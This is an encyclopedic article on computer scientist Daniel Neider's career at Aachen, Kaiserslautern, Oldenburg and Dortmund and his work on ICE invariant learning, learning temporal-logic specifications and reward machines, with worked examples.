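# Daniel Neider: career and work on formal guarantees for software and machine learning

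## Career from Aachen to Dortmund

Daniel Neider is a German computer scientist who works on mathematical guarantees for software and artificial intelligence. Since November 2022 he has been Professor for Verification and Formal Guarantees of Machine Learning at TU Dortmund University. He also belongs to the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security (RC Trust), which three universities in the Ruhr region run jointly, and is a principal investigator at the Lamarr Institute, a German centre for AI research. His field is formal methods, the use of mathematics and logic to specify, build and check computer systems. For most of his career he has tried to make these methods easier to use by adding machine learning, and more recently he has also applied them to machine learning itself.

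### Basic concepts

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case, not only in the cases somebody tested. Even a program that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, which is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. In *Intelligent Formal Methods*, the thesis he wrote to qualify for a professorship, Neider (2022) acknowledges that formal methods take long training, often assume idealised conditions and use a lot of computing power, and that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits. In much of his research, he tries to reduce these drawbacks through automation.

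Computer scientists call the stated requirement a specification. It is a precise statement, usually in logic, of what a system must and must not do. Writing a good one is difficult because it is easy to omit a requirement. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items of the input. A proof establishes only that the system meets its specification, so it does not guarantee anything the specification leaves out.

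Constraint solvers do much of the routine work of proving. These programs find values that satisfy a logical formula or prove that none exist. SAT solvers handle variables that are true or false, while SMT solvers can also handle numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. Suppose a program adds 1 to a whole number x, and the specification requires a positive result whenever x is at least 0. A verification tool uses the solver to search for a violation, which is an x with x ≥ 0 and x + 1 ≤ 0. The solver finds that there is none, which proves the program correct. If the specification also required a positive result for x = −1, the solver would return x = −1, a concrete input on which the program fails.

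A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of symbols and accepts or rejects it. For example, an automaton that accepts exactly the words made of the letters a and b that have an odd number of letters needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and switches between them at every letter. Automata appear in all of Neider's work, partly because a small machine like this describes infinitely many sequences, and partly because the symbols can also stand for the steps of a program or the actions of a robot.

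Logic uses deductive reasoning, which derives conclusions from axioms, while machine learning uses inductive reasoning, which generalises from data. Neider illustrated the difference with football in *A Peek Into The Black Box*, an article in TU Dortmund's research magazine. In his example, an AI system has to identify the players on the pitch from a broadcast. People know that Cristiano Ronaldo cannot be there twice, and a logician would state this as an axiom. A neural network has to infer it from a great many pictures, none of which shows two of him. Neider would give the system the rule along with the data, which he expects to make learning faster, less dependent on large amounts of data and "probably less error-prone".

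### Aachen, the United States and Kaiserslautern

Neider studied at RWTH Aachen University and holds diplomas in computer science and business informatics. On his old Aachen page, *Daniel Neider*, he dates his computer science studies to 2002–2007 and his second course of study to 2005–2008. He calls the second subject business administration there, while the University of Oldenburg's *Computer scientist Daniel Neider appointed* calls it economics and TU Dortmund calls it business informatics. TU Dortmund is right, since the title page of his doctoral thesis, *Applications of Automata Learning in Verification and Synthesis*, lists his degrees as Diplom-Informatiker and Diplom-Wirtschaftsinformatiker.

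In 2008 Neider became a research assistant in Wolfgang Thomas's group at Aachen's chair for Logic and Theory of Discrete Systems. His adviser was Christof Löding, whom he credits with introducing him to automata learning, which means reconstructing a finite automaton from examples or from the answers to questions about it. His thesis applied automata learning to checking programs and to constructing them automatically. He took the oral examination on 25 April 2014, according to Aachen's library record of the thesis (2014). Thomas, Löding and Martin Leucker examined the thesis, and Joost-Pieter Katoen and Thomas Seidl were the other committee members.

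Before completing his doctorate, Neider visited P. Madhusudan at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from August to October 2011. Madhusudan and Pranav Garg, also at Illinois, became his co-authors on ICE learning, a method for finding the facts needed to prove a program correct. Neider used the method in his thesis. After the doctorate he returned to the United States as a postdoctoral researcher, working at Illinois and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) until 2016. There he worked in ExCAPE ("Expeditions in Computer-Augmented Program Engineering"), a project on software that helps people write programs.

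After his time in the United States, Neider returned to Aachen's computer science department as a postdoctoral researcher and left in 2017, according to the University of Oldenburg. TU Dortmund's *First Professorship Filled at the Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security* lists Kaiserslautern directly after the United States, as does the biography for his 2025 talk at the University of California, Irvine, *A Gentle Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. These accounts are compatible, since the Aachen stay fell somewhere in 2016 and 2017 and a short biography can easily leave it out.

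Neider spent the next five years, until 2022, in Kaiserslautern, where he headed the "Logic and Learning" group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) and taught at the city's technical university, TU Kaiserslautern. In Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight*, the group said it worked on verification, on synthesis (generating programs or circuits automatically from a specification) and on tools that help engineers write specifications. All three combined inductive techniques from machine learning with deductive ones from logic. In 2019 Neider also co-organised a seminar called "Logic and Learning" with Michael Benedikt, Kristian Kersting and Phokion Kolaitis at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer science.

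### Three universities in one year

In February 2022 Neider took up his first chair, at Carl von Ossietzky University in Oldenburg. The University of Oldenburg and the Lamarr Institute's *Daniel Neider* give its English title as "Safety and Explainability of Learning Systems", while TU Dortmund gives "Security and Explainability". The discrepancy probably arose because German uses *Sicherheit* for both safety, which concerns accidents, and security, which concerns attackers. "Safety" is better supported, because it is Oldenburg's own translation and Neider used the same wording as the title of an invited talk in Dortmund in December 2021.

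Neider completed his habilitation, the traditional German qualification for a professorship, at TU Kaiserslautern while he held the Oldenburg chair, although it normally comes before the first chair. His thesis is dated June 2022. TU Kaiserslautern's *Newsletter of the department of Computer Science (Summer Semester 2022)* (2022) announced that he had received the *venia legendi*, the right to teach a subject independently, for theoretical computer science. He gave his inaugural lecture, on the learning of finite automata, on 11 July.

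He moved to Dortmund on 1 November 2022. TU Dortmund's research magazine later wrote that he had spent "a year" in Oldenburg, but according to the dates in the university's appointment notice, he was there for nine months.

### RC Trust and the Dortmund chair

The University Alliance Ruhr (UA Ruhr) of TU Dortmund, Ruhr University Bochum and the University of Duisburg-Essen founded RC Trust in 2021. The centre studies whether people can rely on intelligent systems in safety-critical uses. It treats this as a question about people as much as machines, so psychologists and social scientists work there alongside statisticians and computer scientists. UA Ruhr's *Research Center Trustworthy Data Science and Security* lists how to build provable guarantees into machine learning among the centre's research questions, and Neider's chair covers this one.

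The alliance planned twelve professorships for the centre, within a larger programme of up to 50 new chairs, and Neider's was the first it filled. The post belongs to TU Dortmund's computer science department. TU Dortmund cited his combination of logic and machine learning, which it described as in high demand and hardly practised in Germany. A university can be expected to praise a new appointee, and it gave no figures for the claim about Germany, but his work clearly fits the centre's questions. In 2020 he had also published a paper on quality guarantees for neural networks with Emmanuel Müller, the Dortmund data scientist who became RC Trust's founding director.

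The centre has since grown to roughly its planned size. By November 2025 it had filled twelve research professorships and one junior professorship, and had 11 postdocs and 32 doctoral researchers, according to TU Dortmund's *RC Trust Brings Together Top-Level Research on Trustworthy AI*. It no longer depends on a start-up grant, because since 2025 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia has provided permanent funding of 48 million euros a year, which RC Trust shares with three other research centres and a college. Also in November 2025, RC Trust (2025) announced that Nicole Krämer, a social psychologist at Duisburg-Essen, would succeed Müller as director. Neider is one of five members on a list of the centre's scientific board from Müller's time.

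Neider is Principal Investigator for Trustworthy AI at the Lamarr Institute. The institute says he aims to develop methods that produce mathematical proofs and formal certificates for AI systems.

### The group and its projects in 2026

In early 2026, RC Trust listed six doctoral researchers in Neider's group: Jan Corazza, Daniil Kaminskyi, Thomas Krug, Patrick Nossol, Mislav Stojanovic and Mustafa Yalciner. Simon Lutz also works with the group on verification, according to *Testing the limits of today's AI models* (2026), RC Trust's portrait of an American student who spent that summer there.

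Two more people had joined by July, the postdoc Chris Köcher and the doctoral student Paul Fink. Köcher had written his doctorate at TU Ilmenau on automata with different kinds of storage, then held his first postdoctoral position at MPI-SWS. There he began to study large language models theoretically, examining what they can express and how one might verify them. Wilking (2026) reports in *Postdoc Chris Köcher joins Daniel Neider's group at RC Trust* that he plans to continue this work. Fink studied philosophy in Marburg and logic in Amsterdam.

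Neider's personal page at RC Trust names three funded projects, but it also lists papers from 2023 as forthcoming, so it is a poor guide to what still runs. Two of the three are certainly active:

- **Temporal Logic Sketching** develops computer assistance for engineers who write specifications. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funds it. Fink joined the group to work on it, according to Wilking (2026), in *From philosophy and logic to formal methods*.
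- **Verification of Anomaly Detectors** belongs to a DFG research unit, FOR 5359, which applies deep learning to chemical plants. The plants need early warning of failures without constant false alarms, and the data are thin because serious failures are rare. Neider's part is to check the neural networks that raise the alarm.

The research unit entered its second funding phase in 2026. This phase lasts five years, according to Fraunhofer ITWM's *Artificial Intelligence for Chemical Processes*. Neider and colleagues from Kaiserslautern obtained almost 500,000 euros for his subproject, as RC Trust reports in *Checking the AI that checks chemical processes* (2026). They intend to extend verification to more complex networks, including generative models, and to build an assistant based on a large language model so that process engineers can use the verification tools. They also want to trace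 a network's errors to their causes and correct them systematically.

The German Academic Exchange Service supported the third project, LeaRNNify, which connected automata learning with recurrent neural networks. These networks process sequences one element at a time. Neider's joint papers on this subject date from 2021 and 2022, and the project may well have ended.

Some of the group's current work is outside formal verification. In 2026 Meltem Aksoy presented a paper, written with Igli Begolli and Neider, on whether large language models can make code review more efficient without replacing human judgment. RC Trust's *Smarter code review still needs humans* (2026) is about this work.

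### Collaborators

Neider's long-term co-authors mostly come from successive stages of his career. Those from the Aachen years include Löding, Leucker (now in Lübeck) and Martin Zimmermann (now at Aalborg in Denmark), with whom he published on infinite games in 2012 and on logics for robust systems more than a decade later. Madhusudan and Garg at Illinois were his main partners in program verification. At UCLA he began working with Paulo Tabuada on a version of temporal logic that distinguishes small violations of a requirement from large ones. Kersting, at TU Darmstadt, was his co-organiser at Dagstuhl and later his co-author on verifying neural networks.

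Neider's partnership with Ufuk Topcu in Austin, Texas, and Zhe Xu in Tempe, Arizona, has been among his most productive. The three published seven conference papers together between 2020 and 2023, on learning specifications and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Rajarshi Roy, whose doctorate Neider supervised at MPI-SWS, co-authored several of them. Neider told TU Dortmund that he had met the American partners during his postdoctoral years and that in this team the Germans do the theory and the Americans do the experiments. That division does not hold for his research as a whole, since his German groups have also built and released a good deal of software, including tools for learning specifications and for checking neural networks.

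## Learning the facts that prove a program correct

Neider's 2014 doctoral thesis is about practical uses of automata learning. Dana Angluin introduced the best-known form of automata learning in 1987, and Neider writes in the thesis that the subject long seemed to be of purely theoretical interest. His work on proving programs correct grew out of this research. In both, a learner proposes a hypothesis and a teacher accepts it or returns a counterexample, but in the work on programs the learner proposes facts about a program.

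### Automata from examples and from questions

In passive learning, the algorithm receives a fixed set of words, each labelled as accepted or rejected, and looks for an automaton that agrees with every label. It usually looks for the smallest one, on the principle that the simplest explanation is best. In one sample from the thesis, the accepted words are aa, ba and aba, and the rejected ones are ab and the empty word. An automaton with two states is enough, such as the one that accepts exactly the words ending in a, which also classifies the infinitely many words outside the sample. The thesis describes five methods for finding such automata, three of which translate the task for a SAT solver and one for an SMT solver.

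In active learning, Angluin's setting, the learner questions a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a word belongs to the target language, the set of words that the automaton should accept. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed automaton is right. If not, the teacher must return a counterexample, a word that the automaton classifies wrongly. Suppose the target is the set of words with an odd number of letters. The learner asks about the empty word and "a", learns that only "a" belongs, and proposes an automaton that accepts every word except the empty one. The teacher returns "ab", which the automaton accepts even though it has two letters. Angluin's algorithm finds the right automaton in polynomial time, but Neider notes that a needlessly long counterexample slows it down because the learner has to process the whole word.

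The thesis applies these techniques to four problems:

- In regular model checking, words represent the states of a program, and the learner looks for an automaton showing that the program never reaches a bad state.
- For programs that work on arrays and lists, the learner finds statements about all the elements, for instance that they are in ascending order.
- In reachability games on infinite graphs, it learns the set of positions from which a player can force a win.
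- In safety games, where a player has to avoid bad positions forever, Neider stops the learner as soon as it proposes a winning strategy, because early proposals are small and make for compact circuits or code.

Neider had already helped write software for this kind of work. In 2010 he published libalf, a library of automata-learning algorithms, with Benedikt Bollig, Joost-Pieter Katoen, Carsten Kern, Martin Leucker and David Piegdon.

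### Why a loop needs an invariant

A program verifier translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to a constraint solver. This works well for code that runs straight from top to bottom. Loops are harder because the number of passes can depend on the input, and the solver cannot check every possible number separately. The verifier therefore needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass, so that checking a single pass is enough.

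Take a program in which x starts at 0. While x is below 10, the program adds 2 to it, and at the end x must equal 10. An invariant for this loop has to meet three conditions:

1. **Start:** it holds when the loop begins, so it must be true of x = 0.
2. **Exit:** together with the fact that the loop has stopped, it implies the requirement. Any x that satisfies the invariant and is not below 10 must be equal to 10.
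3. **Step:** one pass preserves it. If it is true of some x below 10, it must also be true of x + 2.

An invariant that meets all three proves that the program gives the right result whenever it finishes. Proving that the program finishes needs a separate argument.

Programmers often have a suitable invariant in mind while they write a loop, but Neider observes in his habilitation thesis that expressing it in logic takes training and is easy to get wrong. He considers the lack of automation here one of the main obstacles to using this kind of verification in practice.

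### ICE learning step by step

Garg, Löding, Neider and a fourth colleague introduced their answer, *ICE*, at the 2014 conference on Computer Aided Verification. The name stands for implications, counterexamples and examples. The learner and the teacher are both programs. The teacher has a verifier and the code to be verified. The learner has no access to the code and receives only individual states, meaning values of the variables, from the teacher.

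In each round the learner proposes a formula that fits everything it has received so far, and the teacher checks the three conditions. If they all hold, the proof is complete. Otherwise the teacher's reply depends on which condition failed:

| Failed condition | What the teacher returns | What every later guess must do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A positive example: a starting state that the guess leaves out | Include this state |
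| Exit | A negative example: a state in the guess where the loop stops with a wrong result | Exclude this state |
| Step | An implication: a state in the guess, and the state one pass later, which is outside it | Include the later state if it includes the earlier one |

For the program above, the learner might begin with "true", a formula that every state satisfies, so the start and step conditions hold. The exit condition fails because x = 11 satisfies "true" and stops the loop, but the condition requires x to be 10. The teacher therefore returns 11 as a negative example.

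The learner then tries "x is at most 10". This includes 0, and 10 is the only value it includes at which the loop stops. But it also includes 9, and one pass turns 9 into 11, so the teacher returns the implication from 9 to 11. Since 11 is already a negative example, the learner has to exclude 9.

The next guess is "x is even and at most 10". It includes 0, and the loop can stop only at 10. An even number below 10 is at most 8, so adding 2 gives an even number no greater than 10. All three conditions hold, so the program is correct. The counterexamples 9 and 11 never occur when the program runs, so they show errors in the guesses but not in the program.

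In this case the earlier negative example settled what to do about 9. Often nothing does, because a program can have many valid invariants and the teacher accepts any of them. For example, "x is even and at most 10" and "x is even and between 0 and 10" are both valid, but the first includes −4 and −2 and the second includes neither. A guess that includes −4 but not −2 is wrong, since one pass leads from −4 to −2. Yet the teacher cannot correctly label either number as positive or negative, and for the same reason it could not answer Angluin's membership queries.

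Earlier learning tools made an arbitrary choice at this point. Garg and colleagues call this cheating, and argue that it can keep the learner from finding the simplest invariants or make the search go on forever. An implication gives the learner only information that is certain and leaves the choice to the learner. This seems to me the paper's decisive idea, and later methods in this line all kept it.

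Guesses can come from any source, because the teacher proves every invariant before accepting it. A poor guess wastes a round but cannot lead to a false proof. A large language model could therefore replace the learner. If there are only finitely many candidate formulas, the search must end, because a learner whose guesses are consistent with all earlier counterexamples never proposes the same formula twice.

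### The first experiments

The 2014 ICE learner builds its formulas from inequalities over one or two variables, such as x − y ≤ 2. It starts with the simplest logical structure and small constants, uses a constraint solver to fill in the details, and tries more complex formulas only when nothing simpler fits. Garg and colleagues tested it on 34 programs from a software verification competition and from the literature, and it found an invariant for every one. The verifier CPAchecker solved 28, a machine-learning tool by Sharma and colleagues 26, abstract Houdini 24 and InvGen 22. The ICE learner took less than a second on 27 of the programs and 14.2 seconds on the slowest.

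These are good results on small problems. For six of the 34 programs, the invariant "true" was enough. The comparison with abstract Houdini also depends on a version that the ICE team partly implemented. The machine-learning tool was sensitive to the test runs that supplied its data.

A second learner in the same paper handles statements about all elements of an array. It uses the same kind of automaton as Neider's thesis and extends an algorithm from libalf. It solved all 13 test programs, in 0.4 to 9.4 seconds each. SAFARI, a verifier for programs with arrays, solved seven and was faster on six of those. SAFARI failed on some of the others because it cannot handle programs that assume something about all elements at the outset, such as a search in a sorted array.

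### Three limits and the work that eased them

In his habilitation thesis, Neider lists three drawbacks of the original method. It cannot find several invariants that depend on each other, the learner is slow because it relies on constraint solving, and the teacher needs formulas in a decidable logic, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula is valid. He and his co-authors worked on all three.

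#### Faster learners

Finding a formula that respects a set of implications is a combinatorial problem, because for each pair the learner must include both states, exclude both or include only the later one. In 2016 Garg, Neider, Madhusudan and Dan Roth published ICE-DT, which replaces the constraint-based learner with decision trees, a standard technique in machine learning. A decision tree sorts states by yes-or-no tests. For the example above, it would first test whether x is at most 10 and then whether x is even, and would include only the states that pass both tests. One can read the invariant directly off such a tree, whereas a neural network would usually be too complex for the verifier.

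Ordinary machine learning tolerates some errors on its training data. Neider explains that an invariant learner cannot, because the teacher could then return the same counterexample repeatedly.

ICE-DT also took part in the 2015 competition for syntax-guided synthesis, in which programs search for formulas or code that meet a specification. To enter, Neider, Garg and Madhusudan (2015), in *ICE-DT*, connected their learner and a teacher based on Microsoft's verifier Boogie to the competition's problem format. According to Alur, Fisman and colleagues (2016), in *Results and Analysis of SyGuS-Comp'15*, the new track for invariants had 73 problems and three entrants. Neider co-authored two of the entrants, ICE-DT and Alchemist-CS, and the third was the solver CVC4. Garg, a member of the ICE team, had contributed 51 of the problems.

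A later learner, Sorcar, gives up some generality for speed. It searches a fixed list of simple statements for a selection that together forms an invariant. An older algorithm, Houdini, starts with the full list and removes the statements that counterexamples refute. It needs at most as many rounds as there are statements, but it does not take into account the property to be proved and can spend a long time on irrelevant statements. Sorcar adds a statement only after a counterexample shows that it may be relevant. It needs at most twice as many rounds as there are statements, by a theorem from the original Sorcar paper that Neider restates in his habilitation thesis. For 100 statements, the limit is 200 rounds, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier and GPUVerify, a tool for programs on graphics processors, rely on invariants of this simple form, which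 suggests that the restriction is often acceptable in practice.

#### Functions and concurrent programs

Large programs consist of functions that call each other, and verifiers usually check each function separately. For this they need a contract that states what must hold when the function starts and what is guaranteed to hold when it returns. If nobody has written the contracts, the learner has to find them all at once, and they depend on each other.

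Suppose a function takes x, calls another function f on it, and returns the result plus 1. The learner proposes a precondition P for the caller, a guarantee F for f and a guarantee Q for the caller. The teacher then finds a case that breaks the proof: x is 3, F allows f to return −5, and Q does not allow the final result, −4. The learner must now respect the constraint

P(3) ∧ F(3, −5) → Q(3, −4).

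It can repair the proof by changing any of the three formulas. An ordinary implication cannot express this because it has only one state on the left. An implication with several conditions on the left and a single conclusion is a Horn clause. *Horn-ice learning for synthesizing invariants and contracts* (Ezudheen, Neider and colleagues, 2018) extended ICE to counterexamples of this form.

It is less clear how much the original method could do with several loops. The 2014 paper presented it as suitable for nested loops and loops in sequence, but Neider wrote in 2022 that it excludes both. The 2014 account is defensible, because a condition that links two loops can still have a single state on each side. Horn clauses become necessary for function calls and concurrent programs.

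Horn constraints make learning harder. If the learner marks a constraint's conclusion as false, it must also choose at least one of the conditions to mark as false. The Horn-ICE learner extends the decision trees of ICE-DT with a procedure that works out the consequences of each choice. It also avoids questions that separate the states of one constraint, since ignoring the constraints tends to produce large trees. It runs in polynomial time and always finds a tree that fits the counterexamples if one exists.

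In their preprint, D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues (2017) tested the method on 56 sequential programs and verified all of them, most in under a second. SeaHorn, an established verifier based on Horn clauses, verified 43, ran out of time on three and wrongly reported errors in ten. SeaHorn's developers confirmed that bugs in the tool caused the ten false alarms, so we can learn little from them about the underlying methods. Excluding those ten programs, SeaHorn verified 43 of 46, and it was slightly faster than Horn-ICE on the programs it could verify. Horn-ICE also needed a template for the inequalities in its invariants, which SeaHorn did not, but it had to handle more complex formulas from Boogie.

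The second test covered 24 verification tasks with concurrent or recursive programs. Horn-ICE solved these too, most in less than ten seconds. The hardest was Peterson's algorithm, which keeps two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. It required eight invariants, 370 rounds and 65 seconds. The team did not compare Horn-ICE with another tool on these tasks, because SeaHorn cannot handle concurrent programs and they knew of no other suitable tool.

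#### Logics without a complete solver

Verifying programs that build lists and trees in memory often involves formulas in undecidable logics, where no algorithm can always tell whether a formula is valid. Verifiers therefore translate the problem into a simpler, decidable one. A proof of the translated problem guarantees that the original has one too, but if there is no such proof, the original may still be true, and the teacher has no genuine state to return as a counterexample.

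In *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines*, Neider, Garg and colleagues (2017) let the teacher report why the proof failed instead. The learner uses this to choose its next formula from combinations of a fixed set of statements. This makes the approach usable for such programs, but the verifier is still incomplete, and a correct invariant is of no use if the verifier cannot prove it correct.

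All of these learners also depend on the vocabulary available to them. In the program with x and 10, if the learner can only compare x with constants and cannot express "even", its invariant has to pick out 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 one by one, and the formula grows with the bound. No vocabulary removes the problem altogether, since no algorithm can verify every program.

### Later use

Adrien Champion and colleagues in Japan independently extended ICE to Horn clauses to check functional programs, in which functions can take other functions as inputs. Champion, Kobayashi and Sato report in *HoIce* that their tool solved more of their own benchmarks than other leading Horn-clause solvers. A University of Toronto project, *A Machine Learning-based Invariant Generation Technique*, combined the decision-tree learner of Garg, Neider and colleagues with SeaHorn, the tool that Horn-ICE had competed against.

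Neider's former institute, MPI-SWS, offers the software as *The Horn-ICE Verification Toolkit*, with open source code and a website where users can try it on their own programs. The toolkit includes Houdini, Sorcar and the decision-tree learners. Horn-ICE is also part of a program-analysis package, where its manual page, ZJU-PL's *Horn-ICE*, explains how to run it on C programs after SeaHorn has translated them into Horn clauses.

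## Learning specifications from examples

The methods in the previous section prove that a program meets its specification, but someone must first write that specification. In his habilitation thesis, Neider calls it unrealistic to assume that a correct specification is always available. Engineers may know how a system should behave but be unable to express it in logic, and many may never master the logics involved. Since 2018, he and his co-authors have therefore developed programs that take examples of allowed and forbidden behaviour and return a formula.

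### Linear temporal logic

Elevator controllers and network protocols run indefinitely, so their specifications concern the order of events over time and not a final result. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, is the usual language for such requirements. It treats a behaviour as an infinite sequence of time steps, with each signal either on or off at each step. The formula p means that the signal p is on at the first step. Temporal operators refer to other steps:

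- **X p ("next"):** p is on at the next step.
- **F p ("eventually"):** p is on now or at some later step.
- **G p ("always"):** p is on now and at every later step.
- **p U q ("until"):** q comes on now or later, and p is on at every step before that.

Engineers can nest these operators. G F p, "always eventually p", means that p is true infinitely often. G(p → F q) means that every request p eventually receives an answer q.

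### The 2018 algorithm

The learning task is to find the smallest formula that is true of every allowed behaviour and false of every forbidden one. The size of a formula is the number of different subformulas in it, so G F p has size 3 (p, F p and G F p). Without the size requirement the task would be easy, because a formula could list the steps at which the allowed behaviours differ from the forbidden ones. Such a formula would be hard to read and would reveal nothing about other behaviours.

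Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, turned the search into a series of problems for a SAT solver:

1. Start with size n = 1.
2. Write a constraint that has a solution exactly when some formula of size n fits all the examples.
3. If the solver finds a solution, read the formula off it. If there is none, raise n by 1 and return to step 2.

The constraint has two parts. The first describes the structure of the unknown formula. It numbers the subformulas from 1 to n, with n as the whole formula. True-or-false variables represent which signal or operator is at each number and which subformulas each operator applies to.

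The second part connects this structure to the examples. For every example, subformula and time step, a variable records whether the subformula is true at that step. For instance, if subformula 2 is "X of subformula 1", it must be true at step 5 exactly when subformula 1 is true at step 6. The whole formula must be true at the first step of each allowed behaviour and false at the first step of each forbidden one.

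An infinite behaviour would normally require infinitely many variables, so the algorithm accepts only behaviours that eventually repeat, and stores each as an opening and a loop. For example, "on once, then off forever" has one opening step and a one-step loop. The constraints link the last step of the loop back to its first, so this example needs variables for only two steps.

Since n rises by 1 each time, the first formula found is as small as possible. If no behaviour is on both lists, the search always ends, because a long formula that lists all the differences would fit. Neider and Gavran believed theirs was the first algorithm to learn arbitrary LTL formulas without a template from the user.

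### Why the choice of examples matters

Suppose a warning light p should come on again and again, so the intended formula is G F p. An engineer supplies one allowed behaviour, "off, on, off, on, and so on", and one forbidden behaviour, "on once, then off forever".

At n = 1 the only candidate is p, which is false of the allowed behaviour. At n = 2 the solver finds a formula that fits, either "not p" (p is false now) or X p (p is true at the next step). Both separate the two examples, although neither requires the light to keep coming on. G F p also fits, but it has size 3, so the search stops before reaching it.

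The engineer now adds the allowed behaviour "on, off, on, off, and so on" and the forbidden behaviour "on twice, then off forever":

| Formula | Size | Allowed: off, on, off, on, … | Forbidden: on once, then off | Allowed: on, off, on, off, … | Forbidden: on twice, then off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | false | true | true | true |
| not p | 2 | true | false | false | false |
| X p | 2 | true | false | false | true |
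| F p | 2 | true | true | true | true |
| G p | 2 | false | false | false | false |
| X F p | 3 | true | false | true | true |
| G F p | 3 | true | false | true | false |

G F p is now the only formula of size 3 that fits, and no smaller formula does. Both additions are necessary. The new allowed behaviour rules out "not p" and X p. Without the new forbidden behaviour, X F p ("p is on at some later step") would also fit, and the algorithm could return either formula because they are the same size.

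The variety of the examples matters more than their number. If p is false at the start of every allowed behaviour and true at the start of every forbidden one, the formula "not p" will fit even a thousand examples. The engineer needs examples that rule out each formula simpler than the intended one, and forbidden behaviours that are almost acceptable are especially useful. The algorithm can also produce further formulas that fit the same examples, which helps the engineer notice what the examples don't specify.

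### A faster variant and the experiments

The SAT method slows down as the number of examples grows. Neider and Gavran's second algorithm is faster but no longer guarantees the smallest formula. It runs the SAT method on small random selections of examples, by default three allowed and three forbidden behaviours, until it has a formula to separate each pair of allowed and forbidden behaviours. It then builds a decision tree that uses these formulas as tests and fits all the examples.

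Neider and Gavran tested both algorithms on 192 samples. To make the samples, they took formulas that are common in practice, generated random behaviours and sorted them by whether they satisfied the formula. Each behaviour had ten stored steps, and the samples ranged from 50 to 5,000 steps in total. The first algorithm often ran out of time on samples above about 2,000 steps. The second finished all 192, in 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the first algorithm's. About 70 per cent were the same size, and a few were four times as large. These are good results for speed, but the samples were random, so the tests did not cover the difficulty of choosing examples by hand.

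They also tried the first algorithm on a real protocol, which the nodes of Apache ZooKeeper, a coordination service for distributed software, use to elect a leader. Messages sometimes arrive in an order that makes nodes commit to different leaders. Given 20 orderings with this outcome and 20 without it, the algorithm correctly identified the difference, which was that in the first group node 1 had received no message from node 2 before committing to a leader. However, the researchers had to prepare the data by hand. They left out which leader each node chose, because otherwise the algorithm would have returned the obvious answer that the nodes chose different leaders.

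Later tools are faster. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) write that perhaps the most scalable is a method by Valizadeh and colleagues that runs on graphics processors, though it does not guarantee the smallest formula. In 2020, Roy, Dana Fisman and Neider extended the SAT method to the Property Specification Language, an industrial standard that is more expressive than LTL. For example, it can express that p is on at every second step, whatever happens in between, which LTL cannot.

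### Learning without forbidden examples

An engineer designing a new system can make up examples of forbidden behaviour. For an existing system, people can usually record only what it does. Neider and Roy add that collecting examples of failure from autonomous vehicles or medical devices could harm someone.

If all the examples are positive (allowed), the smallest formula that fits is "true", which is useless because every behaviour satisfies it. A formula that allows only the recorded behaviours also fits and is just as useless. A learner needs a rule for choosing a formula between these two extremes.

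In 2020 Rüdiger Ehlers, Gavran and Neider proposed looking for the strictest specification of limited complexity. They build it from chains, small automata that each describe one forbidden course of events. The user sets the maximum number of states in a chain, and the algorithm combines the strictest chains within this limit that reject none of the recorded behaviours. A higher limit gives a stricter specification.

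For the warning light's two allowed behaviours, a limit of three states is enough for one chain that forbids "on" twice in a row and another that forbids "off" twice in a row. Together they require the light to change at every step. This is stricter than "again and again", and positive examples alone are not enough to tell which requirement the engineer meant. Chains also cannot express every LTL formula, although Neider notes that they cover the vast majority of specifications in case studies.

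A 2023 method by Roy, Neider and colleagues limits the size of the formula instead. Within that limit, it looks for a formula that fits all the positive examples, chosen so that no other fitting formula is stricter. Neider and Roy explain that the algorithm creates the missing negative examples itself. After each guess, it generates a behaviour that steers the search towards a stricter formula, and it stops when it finds no stricter one.

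Recorded data can also contain errors, such as a faulty sensor reading or a wrong label. Any formula that fits every example may then be too large to be useful. In 2021, Jean-Raphaël Gaglione, Neider and colleagues addressed this with a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy some constraints and satisfies as many of the others as it can. They required the formula to be well formed but allowed it to misclassify a few examples.

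### A fact sheet for AI

These methods can also describe an AI system that nobody fully understands. In TU Dortmund's research magazine, Neider gives the example of an elevator. Engineers can program it to return to the ground floor after every job, or they can let an AI system work out a better routine from waiting times and passengers' ratings. The AI controller will probably work well, but the engineers will not know how it decides.

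Neider's group would observe the controller and summarise its behaviour in temporal formulas, which he describes as "a kind of fact sheet for the AI". The sheet lists what the system always does, what it never does and how it reacts to particular events. For example, it might state that the elevator always returns to the ground floor eventually. If the rules conflict with fire regulations, the engineers can retrain the AI on other data. The fact sheet is for engineers, not passengers, since it uses a language that engineers already know from conventional hardware and software.

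A learned rule summarises only the recorded behaviour, so the controller could still break it in situations that nobody recorded. The evidence for the method is also limited so far. The group's prototype produced descriptions that experts could understand, but only in a research setting and for small systems such as an autonomous drone. Neider called this fundamental research and named trials with engineers as the next step.

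### Reward machines

Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward for the learning system, called the agent, depends only on its current situation and action. In many tasks, the reward also depends on earlier steps. For example, an agent that has to fill a machine with wood must collect the wood first. A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles such tasks with a finite automaton that tracks the agent's progress and determines the reward. The agent can then learn a separate way of acting for each state of the automaton.

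At first the user had to supply the reward machine. In 2020 Zhe Xu, Gavran, Neider and colleagues published a method that learns it together with the agent's policy (the rule for choosing actions). The agent starts with a simple guess at the machine and trains with it. When the environment gives a different reward from the one the machine predicts, the episode becomes a counterexample. A solver then finds the smallest machine that agrees with all the counterexamples, and training continues. This resembles the loop between learner and teacher in invariant learning, except that nothing checks the whole guess, so an error stays hidden until the agent encounters it.

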